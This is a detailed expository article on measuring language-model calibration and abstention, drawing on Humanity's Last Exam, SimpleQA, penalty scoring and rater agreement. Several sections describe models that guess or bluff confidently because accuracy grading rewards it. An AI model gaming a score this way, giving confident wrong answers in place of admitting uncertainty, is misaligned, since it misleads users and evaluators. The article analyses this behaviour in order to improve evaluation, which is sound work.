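ECE depends on where the evaluator draws the bins. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a probability of 0.72 and gets 45 right, and gives another 50 a probability of 0.68 and gets 25 right. With ten equal bins, the two groups fall on either side of 0.7. The model is underconfident by 0.18 on the first group and overconfident by 0.18 on the second, so the ECE is 0.18. With five equal bins, both groups fall between 0.6 and 0.8, where the average confidence is 0.70 and the accuracy is 70%, so the ECE is zero. Since models tend to use only a few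 round numbers, an evaluator can often avoid this problem by giving each number its own bin.

Small samples make well-calibrated models look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model's 100 answers fall evenly into ten bins, chance alone will produce an ECE of about 0.10 on average, because accuracy measured on only ten answers can easily differ from the true accuracy. With 2,500 answers, the figure is about 0.02. An evaluator can estimate the ECE expected from chance by simulating a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences and bins.

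Brier scores are also hard to compare between models of different accuracy. The base-rate term is largest at 50% accuracy, so a model that is right 10% of the time and always states 10% confidence has a Brier score of 0.09. That is better than B's 0.15, although B is more accurate and its confidence is informative. The *Brier skill score*, 1 − Brier / [ā(1 − ā)], helps by dividing by the base-rate term. It is zero for the 10%-accurate model and for A, 0.17 for C and 0.375 for B.

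AUROC has a less obvious version of the problem. Suppose B's developer improves it so that it correctly answers 20 of the 35 questions it had got wrong with low confidence, while every confidence stays the same. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.66, because most of the easily spotted errors are gone and B is now underconfident about many right answers. Real models may be changing in this way, since Tan and colleagues found that the errors that declined in larger models were the ones that were easier to detect.

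Averages can hide poor calibration within a subject. Suppose half of A's questions are about history and half about medicine, and it gets 45 of the history questions right but only 15 of the medical ones. Its overall ECE is still zero, but its stated 60% is 30 points too low in history and 30 points too high in medicine. Errors concentrate like this in practice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that people find simple. The best five averaged 96% to 98% accuracy on a single attempt, but across the benchmark 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception. The study didn't measure calibration, but a model that learned from its overall record to say 97% would be overconfident wherever its errors cluster.

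A subject that is missing from the benchmark can't affect the average. Of the 22 benchmarks Devic and colleagues examined, 17 test question answering or common sense, and 15 are multiple choice. They cite an analysis of real chatbot conversations in which only 6.3% of the queries were factual questions.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions with short, checkable answers, is one of the few prominent benchmarks that publish a calibration error beside accuracy. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors describe the procedure in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, another model (o3-mini) judges whether the answer matches the key, and the evaluators calculate the RMS calibration error.

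The first models tested on *Humanity's Last Exam* did very badly. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89%. GPT-5, released after the benchmark, answered 25.3% correctly and had a calibration error of 50%. In August 2025, it was still the most accurate model on Scale AI's leaderboard for the benchmark.

By late 2026, the highest accuracy on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had more than doubled, to 54.8%, while that model's calibration error was 39%. The next two models had almost identical accuracy, but their calibration errors were 20% and 51%. The model with the 51% error was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which is also the source for the GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scores in the table below.

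The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. A model's Brier score can't be lower than the square of its RMS calibration error, because resolution can at most cancel the base-rate term. The final column is the Brier score the model would get by always stating its overall accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Lowest possible Brier | Brier of a constant forecast |
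|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 2.7% | 89% | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 25.3% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Second in late 2026 | 46.5% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| First in late 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Taken as probabilities, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's confidences therefore score slightly worse than giving 46% for every question would, however well they rank its answers. The same calculation doesn't show whether the two leading models do better than a fixed confidence, because their actual Brier scores could be well above the minimum.

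The fall in calibration error since GPT-4o is weak evidence that models have become better at estimating whether their answers are correct. A model that always gave 90% confidence would have an error of about 87% at GPT-4o's accuracy and 35% at the current leader's, a drop as large as the real one. The model with an error of 20% is better evidence. Its average confidence can't be much more than 20 points above its accuracy, so that average must be roughly 66% or less. If it always gave 90%, its error would be about 43%.

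HLE can't show whether that model resembles A or B. Scale Labs explain that a well-calibrated model's average confidence should be close to its accuracy, as in "50% accuracy paired with 50% confidence". A model that gave every answer 46% confidence would pass this test, but its confidence scores wouldn't help anyone find the errors. Reporting an AUROC or a Brier score alongside the calibration error would distinguish the two cases, and anyone with the individual answers and confidences could calculate both.

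How the questions were chosen also inflates the calibration errors. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if several leading models had failed it. A model that is right on 900 of 1,000 questions and gives each answer 90% is perfectly calibrated, but on a benchmark that keeps only the 100 questions it got wrong, its calibration error is 90%. "Humanity's Last Exam" (HLE) acknowledges that the filter lowers accuracy by design, and the filter must raise calibration error for the same reason. It should affect models released since then less, because they took no part in the filtering, but it will still affect them if they share mistakes with the older models. High errors on HLE are good evidence that models fail to recognise unusually hard questions, but a poor guide to how overconfident models are on the questions people normally ask.

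### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores assume the answer key is correct. If the key is wrong on 10% of questions at random, a model that is right on 95% of its most confident answers will appear right on only about 85.5% of them. Calibrated answers with 20% confidence will appear right 18% of the time. Errors in the key therefore look like overconfidence, and the effect is largest where the model is most often right.

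HLE's answer key has many errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions, and only 668 passed unchanged. The team revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved, usually because they lacked the expertise or evidence to decide. A revision may correct the worked solution or the notation, so not all 1,143 had wrong answers. One faulty question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The question asked how often the second model accepts the draft if both models are the same. The key's answer was a rate below 1, because of small numerical differences between hardware operations, but in theory the rate is exactly 1. A model that gave the right answer with 99% confidence would have received nearly the maximum Brier penalty.

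Faults in the answer key vary by subject. Among the questions that failed the first check, 36.8% of the answers in mathematics and 38.2% in biology and medicine were invalid. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers could not decide whether most of the answers were valid. Apparent differences in a model's calibration between subjects could therefore be partly due to differences in the quality of the key.

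Zhai and colleagues tested eight leading models on the revised benchmark and found that accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. If the models' confidence stayed the same, their average overconfidence would fall by 7 to 10 points. That would correct a substantial part of a 20% error but leave most of a 50% error. The measured gain could also be somewhat too large, because the team used leading models to flag suspect answers and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but this process may still have moved the answer key towards answers that models tend to give.

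The automatic judge also introduces errors. Scale Labs note that different judges and prompts can give slightly different results on edge cases, such as how precise a number has to be. An evaluator can estimate the effect by having people check a random sample of the verdicts, plus extra answers that the model gave with high confidence and the judge marked wrong. The estimate has to come from the random sample, because correcting only those extra answers would bias the score in the model's favour.

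HLE's maintainers have corrected questions and replaced some easy ones with harder ones in a version called HLE-Rolling, and in September 2026 they released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original HLE among its legacy evaluations and uses HLE-Diamond in its main index. Results on the smaller set are less precise. Scale Labs report Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy on it as 53.2%, with a margin of 3.1 points, compared with about 2 points for the leading models on the full set. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 80.2% on HLE-Diamond. At that accuracy, a model that stated 90% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of only about 10%, so comparisons with older calibration errors will need to include each model's accuracy.

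## Scoring the choice to answer or decline

Calibration scores assume that a model answers every question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers every question wrongly and gives each answer 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but many readers would have been better off with "I don't know", especially those who ignore low percentages. An evaluator therefore also needs to score whether the model should have answered.

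### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Under accuracy grading, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points more on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible replies, because if the question has a right answer, at least one reply has a chance above zero of being right.

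The table compares two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. *Coverage* is the share of questions a model answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Both are calculated from the published shares.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Coverage | 36.8% | 97.4% |
| Selective risk | 57% | 79% |

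A leaderboard sorted by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, though o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers, because its lead came from guessing. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, while o4-mini got 20.2% right.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives different figures for what appear to be the same two models, taken from the GPT-5 system card (the developer's report on a model's tests and risks). In those figures, the newer model answered 22% of questions correctly, answered 26% incorrectly and declined 52%. The ranking is the same, but the newer model's decline rate differs by 11 points between the two sources, so an evaluator shouldn't treat a decline rate as a fixed property of a model.

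Most prominent benchmarks reward guessing in this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten from popular leaderboards, including Humanity's Last Exam and the programming benchmark SWE-bench, and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench may favour bluffing, because its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors.

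Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem will persist as models learn more, because some questions will stay unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone whose birthday nobody has published. They also prove a result about models fresh from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a simplified setting with calibrated probabilities, such a model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to decline instead, but an accuracy score gives no credit for declining.

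### A penalty sets a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p)L

Now choose a threshold t and set L = t / (1 − t). The expected score becomes

(p − t) / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p, the chance of being right, exceeds the threshold t. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%. Plain accuracy is the case where the penalty and the threshold are both zero. An evaluator can create the same incentives by giving t points for declining and nothing for a wrong answer, which only rescales the score. The idea is old, and Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input. Many school exams also deduct marks for wrong answers.

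Suppose Model G answers 100 questions and gets 57 right and 43 wrong. Model H gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines 40.

| Penalty | Threshold | G's score | H's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 57 | 50 |
| 0.21 | 17.5% | 48 | 48 |
| 1 | 50% | 14 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | −72 | 20 |

G and H tie because G gives 40 more answers than H, which add 7 right answers and 33 wrong ones. If the two are the same model with different policies on guessing, the extra answers are right 17.5% of the time, so they raise the score only when the threshold is below that.

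SimpleQA's own summary score, the *F-score*, has no explicit penalty. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which simplifies to

F = 2 × right answers / (questions + attempts)

G scores 114/200, or 0.57, and H scores 100/160, or 0.625. H scores higher, as it does with a penalty of 1, but by a much smaller margin.

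The F-score also sets a threshold for answering, which depends on the model's own score. An extra answer adds 2p to the top of the fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so it raises the score roughly when p is greater than F/2. H would gain by answering anything it had more than a 31% chance of getting right. A model with an F-score of 0.2 would gain by answering at anything above 10%, so weaker models have more incentive to guess. The threshold can never exceed 50%, which makes the F-score a poor fit for medical or legal questions. The F-score also barely separates the two OpenAI models in Kalai and colleagues' test, at 0.23 for GPT-5-mini and 0.21 for o4-mini, while subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right gives −5 and −56.

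### Separating knowledge from caution

H has 60% coverage and 17% selective risk, while G has 100% coverage and 43% selective risk. Neither measure is very informative alone, since a model could bring its selective risk close to zero by answering only the few questions it found easiest.

These figures don't show whether G is worse than H at recognising its errors or just declines less readily. If G also states its confidence, an evaluator can find out by discarding its 40 least confident answers and counting the errors in the other 60. If 10 are wrong, G could have matched H by declining more. If about 26 are wrong, its confidence was no better than chance for choosing which answers to discard.

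Repeating this at every cut-off produces a *risk–coverage curve*. Model B in the earlier calibration example, which gave 90% confidence to half its answers and 30% to the rest, has a selective risk of 10% at half coverage and 40% at full coverage. Model A, which gave every answer 60%, has a risk of about 40% at any coverage. Plotting the curve requires a stated or internal confidence for each answer, so a model that only answers or declines gives just one point.

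### Telling the model the penalty

If the evaluator doesn't disclose the penalty for wrong answers, the model has to decide whether to guess without knowing how many points it could lose. Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which put the scoring rule in the prompt. For example, the evaluator might tell the model that a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, so it should decline if it is less than 50% likely to be right. A good model should then guess freely when there is no penalty and decline more often as the penalty rises.

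They tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer; otherwise it declines. Each cell in the table shows the average score without this check and then with it. "Told" means the prompt included the scoring rule.

| Model | Accuracy, not told | Penalty of 1, not told | Accuracy, told | Penalty of 1, told |
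|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer might reject the check because it lowers every model's accuracy, as the left column shows. But the check works as intended. Based on the rounded scores, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, while its coverage fell from 99% to 70%, so its selective risk dropped from roughly 28% to 13%.

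A hidden penalty was enough to make the check worthwhile for all four models, so that result alone doesn't justify open rubrics. Without the check, announcing a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. These gains are better evidence for open rubrics because they suggest that the models can adjust to a penalty when it is announced.

The gains in the "Accuracy, told" column are weaker evidence. Declining makes no sense when errors aren't penalized, so the researchers replaced the check with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers. Those gains show that a second attempt helps a little, but they don't measure declining.

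The models adjusted too little at higher stakes. With announced penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. The average score can be written as

coverage × [1 − (1 + L) × selective risk]

The average score is negative when selective risk is above 25% for a penalty of 3, or above 10% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence. The models may instead have had reasonable estimates of their chances but not used them to decide when to answer. Asking for a confidence number with each decision would help distinguish these explanations.

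Testing several penalties is more informative than testing one, because a model that answers at a 50% threshold could be 51% or 99% confident. If a model answered exactly when its confidence exceeded the threshold, averaging the version of the score that rewards declining over every threshold from 0 to 1 would give (1 + accuracy − Brier score) / 2. Using the full range of thresholds would test the model's confidence much as a proper scoring rule does, but through its decisions instead of its stated numbers.

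High penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 10% of questions, a model that knows every answer is marked correct on only 90%, and with a penalty of 9 it scores zero, the same as a model that declines everything. A benchmark with as many doubtful answers as Humanity's Last Exam could therefore make a well-informed model appear to guess recklessly. According to Kalai and colleagues, automatic judges also sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which rewards bluffing.

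### What developers and benchmark makers publish

Some developers now report more than accuracy. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives a net score on the public part of AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions in 41 topics that models answer without web search. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57 points per question. A model could get that score with anything from 57% right and no errors to about 78% right and 21% wrong, so the card also charts the share of right, wrong and declined answers.

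The shares of right, wrong and declined answers matter when comparing Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor, Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 declined less often and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 would rank higher on accuracy, but with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Mythos 5 would lead by more than it does on net score. It would be fair to call them equally good at deciding when to answer only for someone whose own confidence threshold for answering is near 50%.

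Long answers need a different measure, since a model can leave out a doubtful detail without declining the whole question. In its GPT-5 tests on ChatGPT traffic, with browsing enabled, OpenAI reported both the share of claims that were incorrect and the number of correct claims per response, which measures coverage. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were incorrect and responses averaged 7.2 correct claims. For the older o3, the figures were 12.7% and 7.7. The newer model's error rate was almost two-thirds lower, but it made only half a correct claim fewer per response, so it didn't improve mainly by saying less. These figures don't include how often either model declined.

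AbstentionBench's recall measure covers only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. An evaluator therefore has to read recall alongside the model's performance on answerable questions.

### What a decline can mean

A grader who marks a reply "declined" usually doesn't record why. The model may lack the knowledge to answer, the user may need to clarify the question, or a safety rule may prohibit an answer. All three kinds of reply lower coverage, but only the first expresses a lack of knowledge.

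Safety classifiers have already interfered with benchmark results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Classifiers screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and a flagged prompt either got a refusal or went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* also noted a high rate of refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions. A score for such a system depends on both the model's knowledge and the classifiers' settings, and some of the answers may come from the weaker model. Anthropic ran its later AA-Omniscience test on Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards than the public Fable 5.1, so the result measures the underlying model better but is less representative of what the public sees.

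Suppose 15 of H's 40 declines are safety refusals, 5 are requests for clarification and 20 are admissions that it doesn't know. H's coverage is 60% of all questions, but 71% of the 85 that remain when safety refusals are excluded. Someone choosing a system for a biology laboratory needs the 60% figure, because any decline leaves them without an answer, whatever the reason. The 71% figure is the one needed to study whether H recognises gaps in its knowledge, and the penalty calculation should then leave out the 15 refusals too.

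A request for clarification should be scored by whether the question needed it. Under OpenAI's published guidelines, it is better for its models to state uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. Asking for a dog's weight before giving a dose is the right response, but asking which Suez Canal the user means is evasive because there is only one. An evaluator can check whether the question was ambiguous, supply the missing detail if it was, and grade the model's next reply.

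Researchers can use an open rubric with no penalty for wrong answers to check whether a model really doesn't know the answers to the questions it declines. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered an additional 62% or so of the benchmark's questions, and roughly 9% of those extra answers appear to have been right, so most of its declines reflected a real lack of knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 had declined about a third of the questions under the plain prompt, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess, so it could answer about a quarter of the questions it had declined. Declining those questions as a group still made sense at a threshold of 50%, but not at 20%. Both estimates are rough because a model's answers to the other questions can change between runs.

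Sorting replies into right, wrong and declined also ignores hedging, as SimpleQA's grader does. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the three categories simple on purpose, and say it would be good to adapt evaluations to hedged language.

### Who chooses the penalty

One objection is that the evaluator can decide the winner by choosing the penalty. G beats H at a penalty of 0.1 but loses at 0.3, and the answers don't show which penalty is right. Kalai and colleagues accept that the harm an error does depends on the context. For example, making up a lift's capacity limit does more harm than making up what an acronym stands for. OpenAI's guidelines only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, and every positive penalty is consistent with that ranking.

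They reply that stating the penalty removes the ambiguity. A model that guesses when told that errors carry no penalty has followed its instructions, and a reader who disagrees with the penalty can see what it was. Scoring by accuracy also involves choosing a penalty, which is zero and usually unstated.

This addresses the objection about hidden bias better than the one about arbitrariness, because a developer could still publish results only for the penalty that suits its model. For tests with plain prompts, publishing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers would prevent this, since anyone could then apply their own penalty. For open rubrics, the developer would have to publish results at several penalties, because the answers change with the prompt.

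Another weakness of open rubrics, which Kalai and colleagues concede, is that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to decline carefully when a prompt mentions points but keep guessing when someone simply asks for a date. To measure how the model responds to ordinary users, an evaluator has to ask the question without mentioning the penalty, then apply it when scoring the answer.

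## Rating the wording with people, rubrics and models

To score a reply's wording as well as its correctness, an evaluator can ask raters "How sure does this sound?" or "Does this reply communicate its uncertainty well?" The answer to the first question depends only on the reply's words, so "The canal definitely opened in 1869" and "The canal definitely opened in 1859" should get the same rating, although only one is true. The answer to the second also depends on the evidence, since a hedge that suits a disputed date is misleading on a settled one.

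### Counting hedge words

The easiest way to measure how sure a reply sounds is to count words from a list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts any form of "seem" or "appear", plus "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear" and "uncertain". Only whole words match, so "maybe" doesn't also count as "may", and the program ignores a match if a word such as "not" or "never" appears just before it. A second list covers words that signal certainty, such as "clearly" and "definitely".

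The same list always gives the same count for the same replies, but that count can be far from what a reader would notice. "I think it was 1869, but I'm not certain" scores zero because it contains nothing on the list. "From 1869, ships could sail from the Mediterranean to the Red Sea" scores one because the program counts "could" even when it refers to ability. The count also gives "possibly" and "probably" the same weight. The list was designed for explanations of moral judgments, and an evaluator of factual answers would need a different one.

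Longer lists miss hedges too. Terranova and colleagues searched English sentences that a model had written to express various levels of confidence for hedge terms from a 1998 study of scientific articles. Only 67.5% of the sentences contained any of the terms, though some of the rest were confident statements without hedges.

### Turning phrases into probabilities

Evaluators can instead ask people what probability a phrase conveys. Readers differ widely in their answers, as research on verbal probability found long before language models. For example, Ulmer and colleagues report a wide range for "possible". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites work from 2011 that found this variation, and more recent work that found experts and the public often use the same words differently.

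Early studies of language models relied on a small table of such readings, taken from a 2019 survey of about 123 people. The table covers 18 phrases, including "highly likely", "we believe" and "about even". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* criticises it for covering too little of what models write, and offers a much larger dataset. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote answers at five intended levels of confidence. Crowdworkers then rated a sample of 10,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 100, with five ratings per answer.

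For each intended level, they then averaged the ratings from workers who had reliably followed the instructions, and kept only ratings within one standard deviation of that average. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and only 1,622 answers still had the three ratings required for the test set.

Some filtering was necessary, because some workers scored refusals as 100 when they had been instructed to score them as 0. But the filter also removed the ratings of anyone who sincerely found a sentence much more or less confident than it was meant to be. If the other workers had rated like the reliable ones, roughly two-thirds of the ratings would have passed the filter. Only a quarter did, which could reflect carelessness, real disagreement or both. The dataset is therefore a reasonable guide to a typical reading of a phrase, but it understates how much readings vary.

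Terranova and colleagues recorded more of that variation. They had ten raters for each of the seven languages mark the lowest and highest probability that each of 80 sentences in their language seemed to convey. The gap averaged 23 points in English and 29 in Hindi, so even a single reader takes a phrase to cover a broad range.

The raters' ranges fell into separate groups that didn't overlap for 11% of the sentences, including 11 of the 80 in English. In eight of the English ones, only one rater differed from the rest, but the other three divided the raters more evenly: "I barely have any confidence in this", "I guess d" and "There's a chance this is correct". Japanese had 20 such sentences. Some were double hedges, such as "I can't assert it, but it may be a", which some raters seem to have taken as almost no confidence and others as a low to moderate amount. The true disagreement may be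 larger, since the researchers excluded raters who gave unexpected numbers to very confident or very doubtful sentences, including three of the ten Hindi speakers.

Readings also differed between languages. Italian and Hindi speakers gave relatively high numbers to the least confident sentences, and Japanese speakers gave relatively low numbers to the most confident ones. A model wrote the sentences separately in each language, so the differences may come partly from the sentences and partly from the readers. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can't safely apply a table of English phrases to translated replies.

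### Having a model judge how sure a reply sounds

Having people rate every reply is too slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a program trained on human ratings or a language model with written instructions. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* compares ratings from both with the average human rating. The table shows the typical error of each in points, converted from the paper's mean squared errors.

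| Rater | Typical error on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, with the prompt from Yona and colleagues' study | 17 |
| GPT-5, asked directly for a score | 14 |
| Small model trained on the intended confidence levels | 9 |
| Small model trained on human ratings | 7 |

The small models had an advantage over GPT-5, which had only a prompt. The one trained on human ratings learned from the same group of crowdworkers whose ratings formed the test. Still, changing the prompt alone changed GPT-5's error by three points, so an evaluator who uses a model judge should publish the prompt and test it against some human ratings.

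Terranova and colleagues found something similar with a simpler method, which takes the labelled sentences closest to a new one and averages their ratings, giving more weight to better matches. Its average error was 7.5 points, compared with 18.3 for an 8-billion-parameter language model they had trained for the task. The method works well for common phrases but may do worse on a phrase unlike any in the dataset.

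*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses several language models as judges and combines their scores to even out their individual peculiarities. It instructs them to use only the linguistic cues in the sentence, not their own knowledge of the subject. Without this instruction, a judge that knows the canal opened in 1869 might give "It was probably 1859" a low score because the date is wrong.

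Instructions can also define hedging too broadly. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, has a model rate hedging from 1 to 5 and counts opposing arguments as hedges, along with caveats and statements of uncertainty. "Supporters say the tax would raise revenue, and opponents say it would drive firms abroad" could get a high score, although it expresses no doubt about what either side says. The scale is useful for measuring how clearly a reply takes a position, but an evaluator who used it to measure confidence in facts would mistake balanced replies for uncertain ones.

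Even the question "How sure does this sound?" can be ambiguous. If a forecaster says "There's a 50% chance of rain, and I'm certain of that figure," one rater could answer 50 and another 100. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues separate the two meanings with one set of seven phrases for how likely an event is, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another set for how certain the estimate is. They gave nine models simulated forecasts and had them choose a phrase from each set.

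The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again, but they often used the phrases out of order, for example by choosing a stronger phrase for a less probable event. They were worse at describing the certainty of an estimate than the likelihood of an event, and giving them the forecast's summary statistics didn't solve the problem. Choosing a phrase for a number is a different task from rating a phrase, but the result suggests that consistent ratings alone aren't a good reason to trust a judge.

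### Rubrics for communicating uncertainty well

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the British fact-checking charity's public benchmark for chatbots. The charity asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff rated the replies on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency covers whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty, cites good sources, acknowledges its limitations and distinguishes fact from opinion.

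A single mark for all of this shows little about how well a reply communicates uncertainty. If each of the four parts counted for a quarter of the mark, a reply that did everything except communicate uncertainty would get 75%, and so would one that hedged perfectly but cited nothing. The mark could still give the public a rough guide to how easily they can check a chatbot's replies, but it wouldn't show a developer what to fix.

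The rubric also splits uncertainty across headings. Under timeliness, Full Fact asks whether a model acknowledges that its information may be out of date, so a chatbot that warns that a benefit rate may have changed could earn credit there, under transparency, or under both. Full Fact also found that several models described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A general hedge wouldn't help a reader in Scotland, who would need to be told that the rule applies only in England, and the model could say that with complete confidence. Separate marks for doubt, scope, age of information and sourcing would distinguish these cases, and Full Fact could still add them up for a headline score.

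Even experts can disagree when applying narrower criteria. HealthBench is a medical benchmark in which physicians judge whether a chatbot's reply meets a specific criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 combinations of prompt, reply and criterion, and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Among the seven groups of criteria, disagreement was lowest for hedging (19.2%) and highest for seeking context (30.0%).

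These rates look better than they are, because physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. Two graders who said "met" 77% of the time without reading anything would still agree on about 65% of cases. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement of 77.5% and chance agreement of 65% give a kappa of about 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 19.2% disagreement on hedging is hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians marked those criteria as met. If they did so 90% of the time, chance alone would produce disagreement on 18% of cases, so 19.2% would be no better than chance.

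Borgohain and Mariathas then measured where the variation in the marks came from. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4%, so a few harsh graders explain little of the variation. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% was specific to individual cases. Medical specialty, the wording of the criteria and the text of the replies explained little of that share.

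They interpret this remainder as noise in the physicians' judgments, but their model doesn't separate noise from real differences in quality between replies, which both physicians may have recognised. A disagreement rate of 22.5% implies that disagreement makes up only about 60% of the total variation, though that is still a lot. The criterion explains very little of this disagreement, between 3.6% and 6.9% when Borgohain and Mariathas analysed it directly.

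They had more success with the reason for the uncertainty. Physicians had separately labelled some prompts by whether the prompt left out information or involved a question that medicine hasn't settled.

| Type of prompt | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

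Physicians' odds of disagreeing were 2.55 times as high when a prompt lacked context as when it had no uncertainty, while real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. They may agree that a reply should admit the evidence is mixed but disagree about whether it should ask for the patient's age before giving any advice. The criteria for prompts with missing context, such as those on seeking context, may also be harder to apply. The type of prompt explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so neither explanation would account for most of it.

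Borgohain and Mariathas suggest filling the information gaps in test scenarios. This would make sense for testing medical knowledge, but an evaluator of uncertainty communication needs some of those gaps to test whether a model notices them. It would be better to keep the gap and state in the criterion what a good reply looks like. For the dog's dose of prednisone, the criterion could specify whether the reply must ask for the weight first or may give a formula that the owner can apply.

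### When raters agree on the wrong label

High agreement wouldn't settle the matter either. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, each in two versions with the same correct answer. One version was complete ("Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?"), and the other left out who or what the question was about ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the missing information from differences in difficulty.

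Two of the researchers each rated about half of the replies, and both rated the same 600 replies from the whole study. The rating sheets did not show which model had written each reply. Raters labelled the wording as "hedged" if it used phrases like "I think" or "might", "assertive" if it used words like "definitely", and "qualified" if it used words like "likely" or made a plain statement.

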